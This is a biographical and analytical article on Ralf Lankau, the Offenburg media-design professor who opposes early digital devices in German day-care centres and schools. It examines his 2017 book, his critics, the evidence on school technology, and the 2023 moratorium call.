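# Ralf Lankau: from media designer and professor in Offenburg to critic of digital education

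## Design training, web-media books and the professorship in Offenburg

Ralf Lankau is a German graphic designer and art educator who taught media design at Hochschule Offenburg, a university of applied sciences in south-west Germany, from 2002 until he retired in 2026. He has worked with computers since the 1980s, and his job at Offenburg was to teach students how to make things with them. He is also known as an opponent of the early and wide use of digital devices in day-care centres and schools. He set out his case in *Kein Mensch lernt digital* ("No human learns digitally"), published in 2017, with a new edition in 2022. He has also argued it in newspapers, before parliaments and through two associations, the Bündnis für humane Bildung ("Alliance for Humane Education") and the Gesellschaft für Bildung und Wissen ("Society for Education and Knowledge").

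Most of the record of Lankau's working life comes from Lankau himself or from his employer, the university in Offenburg. The university's fullest account is a farewell article, a kind of article that rarely includes criticism. Lankau and the university agree on the dates, but the university is the main source for his achievements there.

### From classical philology to the computer screen

Lankau comes from Lübeck. According to Hochschule Offenburg's *Passionate Educator Enters (Un)Retirement* (2026), he studied classical philology (the study of Greek and Latin texts), art history, German language and literature, and cultural anthropology. The author's note in *Die pädagogische Wende* (2024), a volume on teaching that he edited, describes him as a graphic designer, philologist and art educator with a doctorate. Neither text mentions a design degree or explains where he learned graphic design.

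The list of subjects Lankau studied also doesn't include psychology or empirical education research, and much of the dispute about screens in classrooms depends on research in those two fields. He came to that dispute after working with texts and images and teaching for a long time. In the introduction to the 2024 volume, he relies on other people's studies when he writes about learning losses during the pandemic.

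He began teaching design techniques in 1985, at the age of 24, with both analogue and digital tools. Desktop publishing (DTP) started the same year. Until then, producing a printed page took several people. A typesetter turned the manuscript into strips of text, and a layout artist cut up the strips and pasted them onto board, with gaps for the pictures. A reproduction firm photographed the board onto film, and the printer made plates from the film. DTP moved most of this work onto one personal computer. The designer arranges text and pictures on a screen that shows roughly how the page will print, and the software sends the printer a mathematical description of every letter and line. The first affordable version combined Apple's Macintosh and laser printer with Adobe's page-description language PostScript and a layout program, PageMaker.

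Lankau dates his digital production to 1988, and the author's note lists print, desktop publishing and websites under that heading. The websites must have come later, since the World Wide Web only opened to the public in 1991. He belongs to the generation of designers who learned paste-up, saw software replace it, and had to adjust again when the web arrived. A print designer fixes the position of every element to a fraction of a millimetre. A website's appearance also depends on the reader's browser and screen, so its designer writes rules for the layout instead of drawing a finished one. The designer also has to plan what happens when somebody clicks.

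### The professorship and the late doctorate

In 2002 Lankau became a professor at Offenburg, a university of applied sciences (*Hochschule für angewandte Wissenschaften*, formerly *Fachhochschule*). Such universities train students for particular professions, with a lot of project work. Their professors normally need several years of professional practice, most of them outside higher education. They usually also need a doctorate, but in artistic subjects a strong body of work can take its place. They teach considerably more hours than professors at research universities.

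Lankau took his doctorate in 2014, in his early fifties and twelve years after becoming a professor. Universities of applied sciences have traditionally had no right to award doctorates, and he went to Goethe University in Frankfurt am Main, where Otfried Schütz supervised his thesis. Its subject, in the university's English wording, was "Design as a Form of Knowledge". The degree was in art education, the study of how people learn to draw, shape and look at things, so it is also his only formal qualification in teaching.

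Descriptions of the subjects he taught as a professor differ slightly. Hochschule Offenburg lists media and graphic design, layout for print, design for screens and the web, and interaction design. The short biography that Lankau (2021) supplied for a conference at the University of Marburg lists media design, digital design and media theory. The author's note of 2024 also includes media theory, but his employer's farewell does not.

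Media theory, which asks how a medium affects its users whatever its content, links Lankau's public writing to his teaching. In *Digitalisierung und schulische Bildung*, an early political text of 37 pages written for the state parliament of Hesse, Lankau (2016) argues that the Internet began as a military technology and that networks have served surveillance and control ever since. In support, he cites the media theorist Friedrich Kittler, who said in 1995 that the computer and the atomic bomb were both products of the Second World War that nobody had ordered. Some of the history is questionable. Lankau writes that the military installed a separate network in 1966, but the Internet's forerunner, ARPANET, did not yet exist then, and the military network MILNET split off in 1983. A technology's origins are also weak evidence about its use in a classroom sixty years later. The statement's footer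 gives the address of his graphics workshop in Offenburg.

### The grafik.werkstatt

That workshop, the grafik.werkstatt, is his most tangible legacy. Hochschule Offenburg credits him with founding it and running it as a place where people from different disciplines worked together on media and cultural projects. Two equipment lists, about two decades apart, give an idea of how it changed.

The older one, in Hochschule Offenburg's *grafik.werkstatt*, names Lankau as head. It is undated, but the software places it around 2002, when Photoshop 7 and Macromedia Studio MX came out. Students had 18 Macintosh workstations with two screens each, five of them with extra equipment for video editing and DVD production. The listed programs are all commercial products from Adobe, Macromedia, Maxon and Apple. This was a standard professional studio for its time, and graduates would have used the same tools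 in their first job.

According to the current equipment list in Hochschule Offenburg's *Studying Media in Offenburg*, the workshop's computers now run Linux as well as Mac and Windows systems. The software includes the open-source programs GIMP, for editing photographs, and Inkscape, for drawing logos and illustrations, as well as the commercial Affinity package. The list also includes a printing press, a screen-printing machine, a cutting plotter, a bookbinding machine, a photo studio, and papers, films and inks for experiments. The workshop's description gives handwork and computer graphics equal weight.

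The room's equipment probably reflects Lankau's ideas to some extent, since he ran the place. But the older list covers only hardware and software, so a press may have been there all along. Other parts of the department also moved to Affinity, and its animation studio still lists Photoshop and After Effects.

The open-source programs match a research interest that, according to the university, Lankau kept to the end: media design and production with open-source software that complies with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, which has applied since 2018. No program complies with the GDPR by itself, because the law governs what organisations do with personal data. But GIMP and Inkscape run on the student's own machine without a user account and can work without sending anything to a company, whereas a rented program with a compulsory login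 leaves a record of its user with the vendor. Anyone who can read the code of an open-source program can also check what it sends. Lankau later applied the same preference in his proposals for schools.

### Courses, colleagues and textbooks

Hochschule Offenburg says Lankau also played "a key role" in establishing mgp, the department's design degree programme, but does not specify which parts were his. He chaired the examination board for a time. He also organised professional events in Offenburg and found speakers for them through his associations. Outside the university, he taught intuitive drawing at the Offenburg art school, and he and his students designed a logo for a school in the region.

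Some of Lankau's colleagues in his department work on the kind of system he criticises. The databases and computer networks labs take part in KompiLe, a publicly funded project that adds AI elements to the university's learning platform, Moodle, so that students receive personalised recommendations on what to study. The Hochschule Offenburg page also describes gamified Moodle courses with leaderboards, progress bars and rewards. In his call for contributions to *Die pädagogische Wende*, by contrast, Lankau accepted digital projects only if they used open-source applications and did without learning analytics, the collection and automatic evaluation of data on how pupils learn and behave. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because KompiLe is for adults who have chosen a degree course, while Lankau's public objections mainly concern children and schools.

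His design books are harder to identify than his books on education. Hochschule Offenburg describes him as the author of textbooks and teaching materials on digital, graphic and web design, and on teaching design by hand and by computer, but gives no titles. The department's web page still lists two books from the Heidelberg publisher dpunkt as forthcoming, one on the fundamentals of media design for mid-2006 and one on managing print and digital projects for mid-2007. It is unclear whether either is among the textbooks the university credits to him, because the entry doesn't include an author's name and the books may never have been published.

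The project description above the announcement shows how people in Offenburg thought about media design at the time. According to the description, people get new technology under control fairly quickly, while questions about human beings as makers and receivers of media stay open. The project was therefore meant to discuss content and function, and above all aesthetics and ethics. One listed topic is the use of media in teaching, together with media criticism. The text is unsigned, but it puts people before equipment, as Lankau's later books do.

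Lankau retired on 1 September 2026. According to Hochschule Offenburg, he said goodbye with a saying often attributed to Albert Einstein, that parents who want intelligent children should read them fairy tales. He plans to volunteer, encouraging children and young people to read and developing alternative approaches to digital literacy.

### The school system he writes about

In his public arguments, Lankau assumes some knowledge of how Germany runs its schools. The sixteen federal states are in charge, each with its own education ministry, school laws and curricula, and the federal government has little say. Municipalities usually own the school buildings and pay for the equipment. The state education ministers coordinate on matters that concern all the states through a standing conference, the Kultusministerkonferenz (KMK).

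In December 2016 the KMK adopted a common strategy, *Bildung in der digitalen Welt* ("Education in the digital world"). It committed the states to teaching digital skills across subjects from primary school onward, rather than in a separate computing course. Many schools had neither the networks nor the devices this required. The DigitalPakt Schule, an agreement between the federal government and the states, took effect in 2019 and provided the money. Parliament first had to amend the constitution, which restricted federal spending on schools. The federal government contributed five billion euros, mainly for school networks, wireless internet and display equipment.

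Critics on the left had doubts about the money as well as the pedagogy. Heinemann, Hein and colleagues collected seven essays on digital education, including one by Lankau that contrasts *Medienmündigkeit*, the maturity to judge and use media independently, with trained "competence". In the same collection, Gunhild Böth looks at the DigitalPakt from the municipalities' side and asks in her title whether the money makes sense or is a carrot dangled in front of them. Rosemarie Hein says in her title that no digital education is no solution either, a position Lankau's opponents could share.

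Lankau starts the story earlier, with the "PISA shock" of 2001, when German fifteen-year-olds did unexpectedly badly in the first round of the OECD's international school comparison. Since then, he argues, foundations and business-friendly associations without a democratic mandate have gained influence over school policy, and digitalization has supplied the infrastructure for recording data on pupils' learning and behaviour. He draws on the sociologist Richard Münch, who wrote a 2018 book about what he calls the education-industrial complex. The ministers gave a plainer reason for their strategy, which was that children will need these skills to take part in working life and society. Showing that the foundations have influence does not refute that reason.

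Lankau's statement to the parliament of Hesse is dated 14 October 2016, about two months before the KMK adopted its strategy. In January 2019, four months before the DigitalPakt took effect, Lankau (2019) prepared a text for the Kinderkommission, the federal parliament's commission on children's affairs. He attached four newspaper articles from 2018, the first headlined "The spy in the classroom". Three were from the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and one was from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

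## The 2017 book "Kein Mensch lernt digital" and its critics

Lankau's earliest known criticism of digital teaching, from 2014, is about universities. After some 160,000 people signed up for a single online course at Stanford in 2011, universities began to consider MOOCs (massive open online courses), which usually consist of recorded lectures with built-in tests. The German Academic Exchange Service brought Lankau together with Jörn Loviscach, a professor of engineering mathematics who taught on YouTube, and printed their conversation in *Die Internationalisierung der deutschen Hochschule im Zeichen virtueller Lehr- und Lernszenarien* (2014) by Giehle, Lankau and colleagues.

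The management in Offenburg had asked its professors to join in, and Lankau was arguing with his rector about it. His main objection was that nobody can supervise 160,000 students or mark their work, so the tests have to run automatically and the teacher has to cut the material down to what a machine can check. He also expected universities to save on staff by buying in courses, until students everywhere heard the same lecture and gave the same answers. Loviscach shared many of these worries, but he wanted computers to explain things like fractions so that he could use class time for working with his students. When he mentioned that viewers thanked him for explaining what their teachers couldn't, Lankau conceded that videos can convey factual knowledge, but this wasn't what he understood by a university.

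One remark in the conversation fits poorly with his later position. He said Offenburg had introduced Moodle because it lets a teacher "program" learning and decide what each student sees next. He thought this control was counterproductive for students, but said he could do such a thing in primary school, where children still have to learn how to learn. By 2017 he wanted primary schools to do without digital devices. In the earlier remark he may have meant the fixed order of tasks rather than the software, but he clearly hadn't yet made small children the centre of his case.

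Lankau gave his political explanation the same year in *Ein bornierter Bildungsbegriff* ("A narrow-minded concept of education", 2014). He calls the priority given to science and technology subjects military logic, and adds Apple, Amazon and Google to the military-industrial complex that President Eisenhower warned of in 1961. He reused the passage almost word for word in his 2016 statement to the parliament of Hesse.

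Schools became Lankau's main subject in the autumn of 2016. In October the federal education minister, Johanna Wanka, announced a first version of the DigitalPakt. That month Lankau posted his statement for Hesse to futur iii, his website on digital technology between the promise of freedom and total surveillance. In *Digitalisierung als Heilslehre* ("Digitalization as a doctrine of salvation"), Lankau (2017) also lists a post of 10 November against a manifesto that called for nationwide education servers, and an article of 14 December in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*.

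In the statement for Hesse, Lankau traces his views to his working life and describes no turning point. He mentions that he taught for a distance-learning university in Darmstadt from 1990 to 2005.

### The argument of the book

The book's title is first of all a point about words. Lankau used the sentence in a September 2017 guest article for Zukunftsmotor, *Kommt nach der „Industrie 4.0“ nun die „Bildung 4.0“?*, where he explained that education is bound to a person and that person's consciousness, while digitalizing something means making it machine-readable, a format in which nobody learns. A school minister could agree with this and still buy tablets for schools, so the case against school digitalization has to come from the rest of his argument.

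In the introduction to the 2022 edition, Lankau starts with Comenius, the seventeenth-century educator who wrote an illustrated textbook for learning Latin. Once every child has the same book, with set questions and valid answers, an assistant can give the lesson, who only has to compare the child's answers with the printed ones. Learning software does the same job faster, presenting material, repeating it and testing it. Lankau writes that books or apps would be a good option if school were only about memorising.

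Lankau wants schools to teach children to think, and he says they need another person for that. He cites Kant's 1786 essay on orientation in thinking and Martin Buber's line that a human being becomes an I through a You. He concedes that media can support learning, but says people learn through dialogue, discourse and controversy. In a later essay, *Die ich rief, die Geister, werd ich nun nicht los …*, he gives as the reason that a machine doesn't understand the text it displays or the task it sets next.

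Lankau next argues that a company that wants to sell education as a service must claim that it can steer learning and offer proof of success. It therefore needs measurements, which learning analytics supplies. The vendor turns each pupil's records into a profile and calculates the next task from it. Lankau traces the wish to measure everything back to psychologists such as William Stern and Hugo Münsterberg before the First World War. He overstates what measurement can do when he writes that five personality traits give a precise picture of someone's mental resilience, sexual preferences and much more. Psychologists use these traits to describe broad tendencies.

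Lankau ends his argument by asking who benefits. His main example is Bertelsmann, whose foundation publishes studies and proposals on improving education while the company lists online education as a field for growth. He describes a triangle in which foundations commission studies, the studies make political decisions seem necessary, and the decisions help the parent companies.

In the 2017 article on salvation doctrine, Lankau expects digital education to develop in two phases. In the first, technology firms train teachers to use their products. In the second, automatic systems with synthetic voices take over the teaching, and the teachers stay on as coaches. He admits that this isn't in the ministries' plans and says he found it in the industry's papers. His strongest example is Fritz Breithaupt, a professor of German in Indiana who predicted computer teachers for 2036. When Breithaupt's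 daughter struggled with mathematics, he hired a student to tutor her and called this the best method of learning, though not an economical one.

The weak point is the inference from the machine's lack of understanding to the pupil's. A book doesn't understand its reader either, yet people come to understand a great deal by reading, and in the 2017 edition Lankau himself calls for strengthening reading as the primary media skill. He could reply that pupils talk about a book with their teacher afterwards, but they can do the same after using a program. His argument is strong against software that replaces the teacher or sends data to its vendor. It is much weaker against a program that runs offline in a lesson led by a teacher, and in 2017 he accepted such uses from about the sixth or seventh school year. He also made the argument before chatbots that hold open conversations were in general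 use.

### Asimov's lonely pupil

The 2017 edition uses Isaac Asimov's 1951 short story "The Fun They Had" to illustrate the replacement of teachers. In 2157, eleven-year-old Margie learns at home from a mechanical teacher. It shows her lessons on a screen, sets tests and marks her homework, which she has to feed into a slot. Her friend Tommy finds an old printed book about schools where a human taught and all the children sat together. While her machine starts on fractions, Margie thinks about how much those children must have enjoyed school.

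Lankau puts the story at the start of his section on the "digitally measured and steerable human being", just before a passage on learning from apparatus as a constant of history. It suits his argument because Margie's machine presents, repeats and tests. But the machine also works. When she does badly in geography, an inspector finds that it has been going too fast for her, slows it down and declares her overall progress satisfactory. Margie misses the company of other children. The story therefore supports Lankau's view of school as a social place, but it does not support his claim that teaching by machine has to fail.

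### What he did with the evidence

Lankau supported that claim in 2017 with a selective reading of studies. In the guest article for Zukunftsmotor he wrote that no valid study showed a benefit from digital technology in lessons and that all known studies showed the opposite. But one of the studies he used that year found neither benefit nor harm. It followed more than 1,300 pupils in Hamburg who brought their own devices to school, and the city's school minister said they had learned neither clearly better nor clearly worse than pupils in other classes. Lankau joked that "bring your own device" meant "Begin Your Online Desaster", and he repeated the joke in the text he prepared for the Kinderkommission in 2019.

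He also quoted a sentence saying that more digital media don't in themselves improve results and that the teacher matters, which he attributed to a 2015 OECD study on computers and learning. A year earlier, in the statement for Hesse, he had attributed the same words to Wilfried Bos, who led a school study for Deutsche Telekom. According to Lankau, Bos had gone on to recommend more technology and more training.

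His opponents could be just as careless. The guest article deals with a report for the Bavarian business association vbw, in which thirteen academics wrote that primary pupils with weekly computer lessons did significantly better in mathematics and science. The study they cited had found that these pupils did significantly worse. Newspapers printed corrections, but the association kept its demand for more digital schools. The study's finding is only a correlation, and teachers may well put weaker pupils in front of a computer more often.

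Lankau made his most useful point about research in the statement for Hesse. He wrote that there was plenty of public money for developing digital teaching materials but hardly any for parallel classes that learn the same content with traditional materials. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether the device or the extra attention helped.

### Two editions, five years apart

Lankau calls the 2022 edition completely revised, though it keeps the nine chapters of the 2017 edition in the same order. The main text grew from about 170 pages to about 220. The chapter on data protection and cybersecurity kept its seven section headings and grew from fifteen pages to about twenty. The chapter on how people learn has eight pages in both editions, well under half the length of the chapter on the history of digital technology as control.

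The final chapter, on what to do, grew the most, from 32 pages to 50. It ends with a twelve-page section on digital infrastructure for schools, so the later book deals more with which technology a school should have.

A section on the cost of the digital school no longer appears in the table of contents. In the guest article, Lankau had calculated that five billion euros over five years for 40,000 schools comes to 25,000 euros per school per year. Researchers working for the Bertelsmann foundation had estimated the real cost at 70,000 to 135,000 euros a year for a school of 750 pupils with one computer for every five pupils. The federal money would therefore cover about a third of the cost at best, and a tenth or less if every pupil had a device.

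The main addition is a discussion of the pandemic. In the new introduction, Lankau treats the school closures as an involuntary field trial of digital technology and says it failed.

### The dispute with Andreas Schleicher

Lankau has quoted the same sentence by Andreas Schleicher, who runs the OECD's PISA tests, for two different purposes. In the 2017 guest article, he supports his own case with Schleicher's statement that technology in schools does more harm than good. In *Die pädagogische Wende* (2024), he also quotes the second half of the sentence, where Schleicher gives the reason: "because we have not succeeded" in integrating it well. There Lankau treats Schleicher as an opponent, a technocrat who blames poor implementation for what Lankau considers a failure of principle.

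Lankau's principle is that digital technology is automation. It standardises learning and tests it automatically, he argues, which makes it unsuitable when pupils are supposed to understand something. He cites the title of Jesper Balslev's dissertation, *Evidence of a Potential*, in support, and describes the promise of school technology as one that nobody has kept or can keep.

Lankau is right that Schleicher's explanation is hard to refute. After every disappointing result, someone can say that the school hasn't integrated the devices properly yet. But Lankau's own principle has the same weakness, because he can attribute any good result to mere repetition or to the teacher. A fair test would compare classes that use the software with classes that don't, in lessons that aim at understanding and have a teacher present.

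In both 2022 and 2024, Lankau cited a study by Per Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen (2021), which used the results of about 350,000 Dutch primary pupils, who sit national tests twice a year. In 2020 one round took place shortly before the schools closed for eight weeks and the other after they had reopened. The researchers compared the pupils' progress between the two rounds with progress over the same months in the three previous years. The 2020 pupils fell behind by about 3 percentile points, or 0.08 of a standard deviation. This is roughly what pupils learn in a fifth of a school year, about the length of the closure. Children of less educated parents lost up to 60 per cent more.

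The study is large and careful, and Lankau reports its main result correctly. Children in the Netherlands learned little or nothing at home despite the country's excellent broadband, which is good evidence against the idea that an internet connection and a laptop can replace a school.

The school closure is poor evidence about devices in a classroom. It took away the teacher's presence, the other children and the daily routine all at once, leaving the screens, and nobody can separate their effect from the rest. Lankau nevertheless writes, as a lesson of the pandemic, that the earlier children are introduced to digital devices, the more their development and learning suffer. Engzell and his colleagues did not compare children introduced to devices early with those introduced to them late.

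He also concludes that nothing can replace in-person teaching, in any type of school or at any age. He cites, among others, a Swiss study by Martin Tomasik, Laura Helbling and Urs Moser (2020), which compared pupils' learning during eight weeks of school closure with the eight weeks before. Lankau reports that the differences between pupils grew, but leaves out that primary pupils learned more slowly while secondary pupils learned about as much as before. These results fit his demand to keep devices away from young children much better than his claim that nothing can replace in-person teaching at any age.

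### Elschenbroich's examples from mathematics

Hans-Jürgen Elschenbroich, who used to work for the school media advisory service of North Rhine-Westphalia, challenges Lankau's principle. His *Kein Mensch lernt digital, aber …* ("No human learns digitally, but …"), probably from 2022, responds to the 2017 edition. He agrees with many of the book's general statements about teaching. He also shares the worry about equipment programmes, since he thinks a device alone contributes nothing to learning, and he wants a considerable part of the money to go to software, teacher training and technical support.

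Elschenbroich complains that the chapter on media and lessons, the central one for schools, does not cover how to teach a subject, and that Lankau never asks how pupils could learn something better with digital media, least of all in mathematics. He distinguishes watching a video from using a tool, because tools change what counts as a basic operation. The set square made drawing perpendiculars a basic operation and the pocket calculator did the same for taking roots. Geometry software now does so for angle bisectors and for figures that move.

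All his examples use GeoGebra, a program that links equations to drawings. For example, the graph of the quadratic function y = a(x − d)² + e is a parabola with its vertex at (d, e). Pupils traditionally learn such functions as equations to rearrange. In GeoGebra they can change d and watch the curve move sideways, or change e and watch it move up or down. If the parabola opens upwards and they raise e from below zero, the two points where it crosses the x-axis move closer together, meet at the vertex when e reaches zero, and then disappear. The formula for the zeros, x = d ± √(−e/a), describes what they have just seen.

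By Thales' theorem, a triangle has a right angle at C if C lies on a circle whose diameter is the opposite side. He drops the condition that C lies on the circle. When a pupil drags C inside the circle, the angle grows beyond 90 degrees, and when the pupil drags it outside, the angle shrinks below 90. The right angle is the borderline between the two cases, which gives the pupil a reason to ask for a proof. In a system of equations with three unknowns, each equation becomes a plane in space, and the planes may meet in a point, in a line or nowhere. In calculus, pupils magnify a curve until it looks straight, which prepares them for the slope at a point.

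None of this is repetition, and the program doesn't test or grade anyone. The teacher chooses the task and leads the discussion, as Lankau wants. GeoGebra can run offline on a school's own computers, which meets his condition that there be no return channel to a vendor. His suspicion of the market has some basis here, since the Indian education company Byju's bought GeoGebra in 2021.

Elschenbroich says he doesn't mean his text as a fundamental attack. He calls the computer an amplifier that can make good mathematics teaching better and bad teaching worse. This is close to Schleicher's position, and it contradicts the one Lankau took in 2024. Lankau seems not to have replied, and the contents of the 2022 edition still have no section on mathematics.

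Elschenbroich's examples show what a lesson can look like, but he does not measure results. *The potential of digital tools to enhance mathematics and science learning in secondary schools* (2020), by Delia Hillmayr and colleagues, is closer to the comparison Lankau had asked for. It pools 92 studies that compared pupils learning with and without digital tools. Pupils who used the tools did 0.65 standard deviations better on average. The advantage was larger where teachers had received training, and tended to be larger where the tool supplemented other teaching than where it replaced it. Pooled averages like this are often too high, because small studies are more likely to be published if their results are good. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that school technology inherently fails.

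More recent evidence supports Lankau on distraction. In *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance* (2025), Alp Sungu and colleagues report a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 students at ten Indian colleges. Where students had to hand in their phones before class, grades rose by about 0.09 of a standard deviation, and weaker students gained most. The results for private phones and for a geometry program point in opposite directions, so a single verdict on "digital technology in class" is too coarse. Neither study covers day-care centres or primary schools, where Lankau's demands are strictest.

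## The campaign groups and the 2023 call for a moratorium

Lankau campaigned with others for day-care centres and primary schools without screens. In mid-2017, the year his book came out, he was the person legally responsible for an open letter to the state education ministers' conference, and he gave his graphics workshop in Offenburg as the address (Lankau, 2017). The letter's references include the corrected version of the Bavarian business association's report. In 2023, he helped to start a call for a moratorium, which some forty academics and doctors signed.

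### Associations and edited volumes

The Bündnis für humane Bildung, which Lankau initiated and co-founded, also seems to date from around 2017. It campaigns against the early use of digital devices in day-care centres and schools.

The Gesellschaft für Bildung und Wissen (GBW), on whose board Lankau has sat, dates from about 2010. Its members at first objected to the reforms that followed the PISA shock, especially standardised tests and curricula built around competences instead of subject knowledge. Its position on digital teaching is now close to Lankau's. The GBW's *Zehn Jahre Digitale Bildungsrevolution* (2025) describes the promised digital revolution in hindsight as a programme for turning schools into markets, though perhaps not only that. Its main charge is that a link between pupil and machine replaces the relationship between teacher, pupils and subject, and leaves the teacher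 as a coach. Lankau had predicted this in 2017.

The Federation of German Scientists (Vereinigung Deutscher Wissenschaftler, VDW) has more prestige. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and other nuclear physicists founded it in 1959 to make scientists take responsibility for the consequences of their work. Lankau is a member, and Paula Bleckmann, a professor of media education, led the federation's study group on the digitalization and economization of education. Bleckmann and Lankau edited *Digitale Medien und Unterricht* (2019), which opens with a greeting from the federation's chairman, a climate researcher, to a conference on children and screens.

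Lankau edited three more volumes in the next five years. *Autonom und mündig am Touchscreen* ("Autonomous and mature at the touchscreen") appeared in 2021. Lankau's chapter *Wenn aus Science-Fiction Realität wird* probably comes from this book. It describes pupils who share a room, so that fewer supervisors are needed, but sit alone with headphones and follow instructions from the computer. In his introduction to *Unterricht in Präsenz und Distanz* (2023), Lankau gives the education ministers a school report for the pandemic and fails them. The contributors included Thomas Breyer-Mayländer, who was Lankau's colleague in Offenburg, and the Augsburg education professor Klaus Zierer, who signed the moratorium call later that year.

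The 2024 volume *Die pädagogische Wende* includes a note that its contributors disagree with one another, so contributing a chapter does not imply agreement with Lankau. The signatures under the moratorium call are a better measure of his following than the tables of contents of his books.

### The call of 17 November 2023

The Gesellschaft für Bildung und Wissen (GBW) published the call in a short version and a longer one of nine or ten pages. Reports put the number of signatories at 40, but the list in its *Scientists call for moratorium on digitalisation in kindergartens and schools* has 41 names. Seven are physicians, among them the psychiatrist Manfred Spitzer, already well known for his attacks on screen use. Six work in mathematics or mathematics education, and three teach at the Freie Hochschule Stuttgart, which trains teachers for Waldorf schools. The list also includes a lung specialist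 and a professor of criminal law, but only a few researchers on media or digital education. At least nine signatories had retired or left the posts listed beside their names.

The headline calls for a moratorium, or temporary halt, for day-care centres and schools without specifying an age. The short version calls for one "particularly" for early education up to the end of Year 6, when pupils are about twelve. It doesn't specify what should happen in the higher years, nor whether schools should put away their existing tablets or only stop buying new ones.

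The signatories base their argument on the duty of care. They write that children have only one educational biography, so nobody should experiment on them further until the consequences can be assessed. They want researchers to examine medical and psychological effects, teaching, and the implications for democracy. The short version sets no end date for the halt and no test for ending it. A complete halt would also make such a test harder, because researchers can only compare classes with and without devices if some classes use them. Lankau had asked for this kind of comparison in 2016.

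The call describes the effects of digital media as "often scientifically unclear", then refers to growing evidence of enormous damage. Much of this evidence concerns life outside school. The United States Surgeon General's 2023 advisory was about social media. The German paediatricians' guideline recommends that children have less screen time, no devices of their own and no unsupervised internet access. Neither compares lessons with and without a tablet. The two documents most relevant to schools are a Swedish statement and a UNESCO report.

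### What the Karolinska professors wrote

In early 2023 the Swedish government asked for comments on a draft national strategy for digital technology in schools from 2023 to 2027. The Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, replied on 28 April with Thorell, Klingberg and colleagues' *Beslut om yttrande över förslag till nationell digitaliseringsstrategi för skolväsendet 2023–2027* (2023). Its five authors, professors of psychology, neuroscience and neonatal medicine, reviewed existing research rather than carrying out a new study.

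They strongly criticized the draft. According to didacta, a German education magazine, they called the assumption of positive effects "not evidence-based" and wrote that digitalization had large negative effects on what pupils learn. The call therefore correctly describes them as critics of school digitalization. But in the same consultation, Linnéuniversitetet (2023), a university in southern Sweden, welcomed the draft as a big step forward from the previous strategy, while the school doctors' association, Svenska Skolläkarföreningen, urged caution and more research.

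One quotation in the call's long version probably does not come from the institute. It states that screens obviously have great disadvantages for small children and hinder learning and language development. *Swedish education minister listens to science* (2023), published by diagnose:funk, a group that campaigns against mobile-phone radiation, attributes a sentence with the same beginning to the education minister, Lotta Edholm. If she is the source, the call presents a politician's summary as the words of five professors.

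Lankau also overstated what Sweden did next. In December 2023 he wrote in *Unesco-Bericht zu IT in Schulen fordert mehr Bildungsgerechtigkeit* (Lankau, 2023) that Sweden had removed tablets from preschools and primary schools. According to diagnose:funk, the government withdrew its decision to make digital devices compulsory in preschools, which does not stop preschools from using tablets.

A group of German education researchers and practitioners answered the Swedish professors in February 2024 with Campus Schulmanagement's *Wir sollten uns nicht durch die Stellungnahme des Karolinska-Instituts beirren lassen* ("We should not let the Karolinska Institute's statement put us off"). Some came from the Tübingen Center for Digital Education, according to the center's *Don't be put off by the Karolinska Institute's statement* (2024), so they too have a professional stake. The group concedes that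 people on average understand texts less well on a screen than on paper, as several pooled analyses have found, but objects that replacing a book with the same text on a tablet is a poor use of the device.

They also object to the picture of lessons in which children look for information online by themselves. Primary pupils would learn little that way, they write, but good software provides explanations, questions and feedback. They cite Chauhan's 2017 analysis of 122 studies, which found better results with digital media, including in primary school. This analysis challenges Lankau more directly than the evidence from secondary schools, though it has little bearing on day-care centres. The group concludes that a medium has no effect by itself, just as a child learns nothing from a book on climate change that stays on the shelf.

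### Lankau and the UNESCO report

Lankau objected to headlines about UNESCO's 2023 report on technology in education that said UNESCO wanted to ban smartphones from schools. He wrote that the report rejects the vendors' business models, not technology. He even quoted a passage warning that schools can put pupils at a disadvantage by shielding them from new technology.

Many of his points match the summary of UNESCO's 2023 report *Technology in education*. It finds little robust evidence that technology adds value in education, and notes that much of the evidence comes from companies that sell it. Only 7 per cent of education technology companies in the United Kingdom had carried out randomised trials. Of 163 products recommended during the pandemic, 89 per cent could collect data on children. Peru distributed more than a million laptops without building them into the teaching, and learning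 didn't improve.

But Lankau goes further than UNESCO when he writes that the benefit of digital media for lessons remains unproven after more than forty years. UNESCO reports small to medium-sized positive effects on some types of learning. Its most striking example is from China, where recordings of good lessons reached 100 million rural students and improved their results by 32 per cent. This example shows a benefit from simple technology, though it is not evidence for personalised software.

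The call's short version is more one-sided than Lankau's own article. It takes only one point from the 2023 report, the criticism that economic interests come before learning. It also says that the pandemic demonstrated the failure of systems that replace teachers. According to UNESCO, however, online learning kept education from collapsing during the pandemic and could reach over a billion students, although at least half a billion had no access to it. UNESCO and Lankau largely agree on the importance of teachers. A UNESCO press release (2023) mentions evidence that the benefits of technology disappear when schools use it to excess or without a qualified teacher.

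### "Dumber, not smarter"

News outlets reduced the call to the statement that lessons with tablets and laptops make pupils dumber. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* used it as a headline, and the technology site heise online and the tabloid *Bild* ran similar ones. The statement isn't in the call's short version, but Germany's international broadcaster Deutsche Welle attributed it to Lankau in *Do computers make children 'dumber, not smarter'?* (2023). He was referring to children up to the age of ten.

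Deutsche Welle wrongly described Lankau as a professor at "Hochschule Offenbach", and the Indian magazine Frontline reprinted the mistake. Offenbach is a different town, some 200 kilometres from Offenburg. The Deutsche Welle article also gives the call's age range as four to eleven, although the call includes day-care centres, which take younger children.

The broadcaster asked two outside researchers for their views. Maria Hatzigianni, who works on digital technology in early childhood and has helped the Greek government with learning apps for kindergartens, placed Lankau in an old tradition of panic about new technology and mentioned Socrates' worry about writing. This comparison doesn't show that he is wrong, since some warnings about new products have been right. Prakash Ranganathan, a cyber security researcher in North Dakota, called the evidence mixed. He said that overuse may harm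 concentration, but that it is unclear whether such effects last, and that some digital programs improve reading and arithmetic.

### The media educators reply

The Gesellschaft für Medienpädagogik und Kommunikationskultur (GMK), the German association of media educators, replied to the call on 11 December 2023 with its *Positionierung zum Moratorium der Digitalisierung in Kitas und Schulen*. GMK's day-care group wrote it because the press was spreading the call. The group accepts part of the call's diagnosis, agreeing that public debate about schools is too often only about equipment and that rules should depend on the pupils' age. It also thinks children should not have free use of their own devices.

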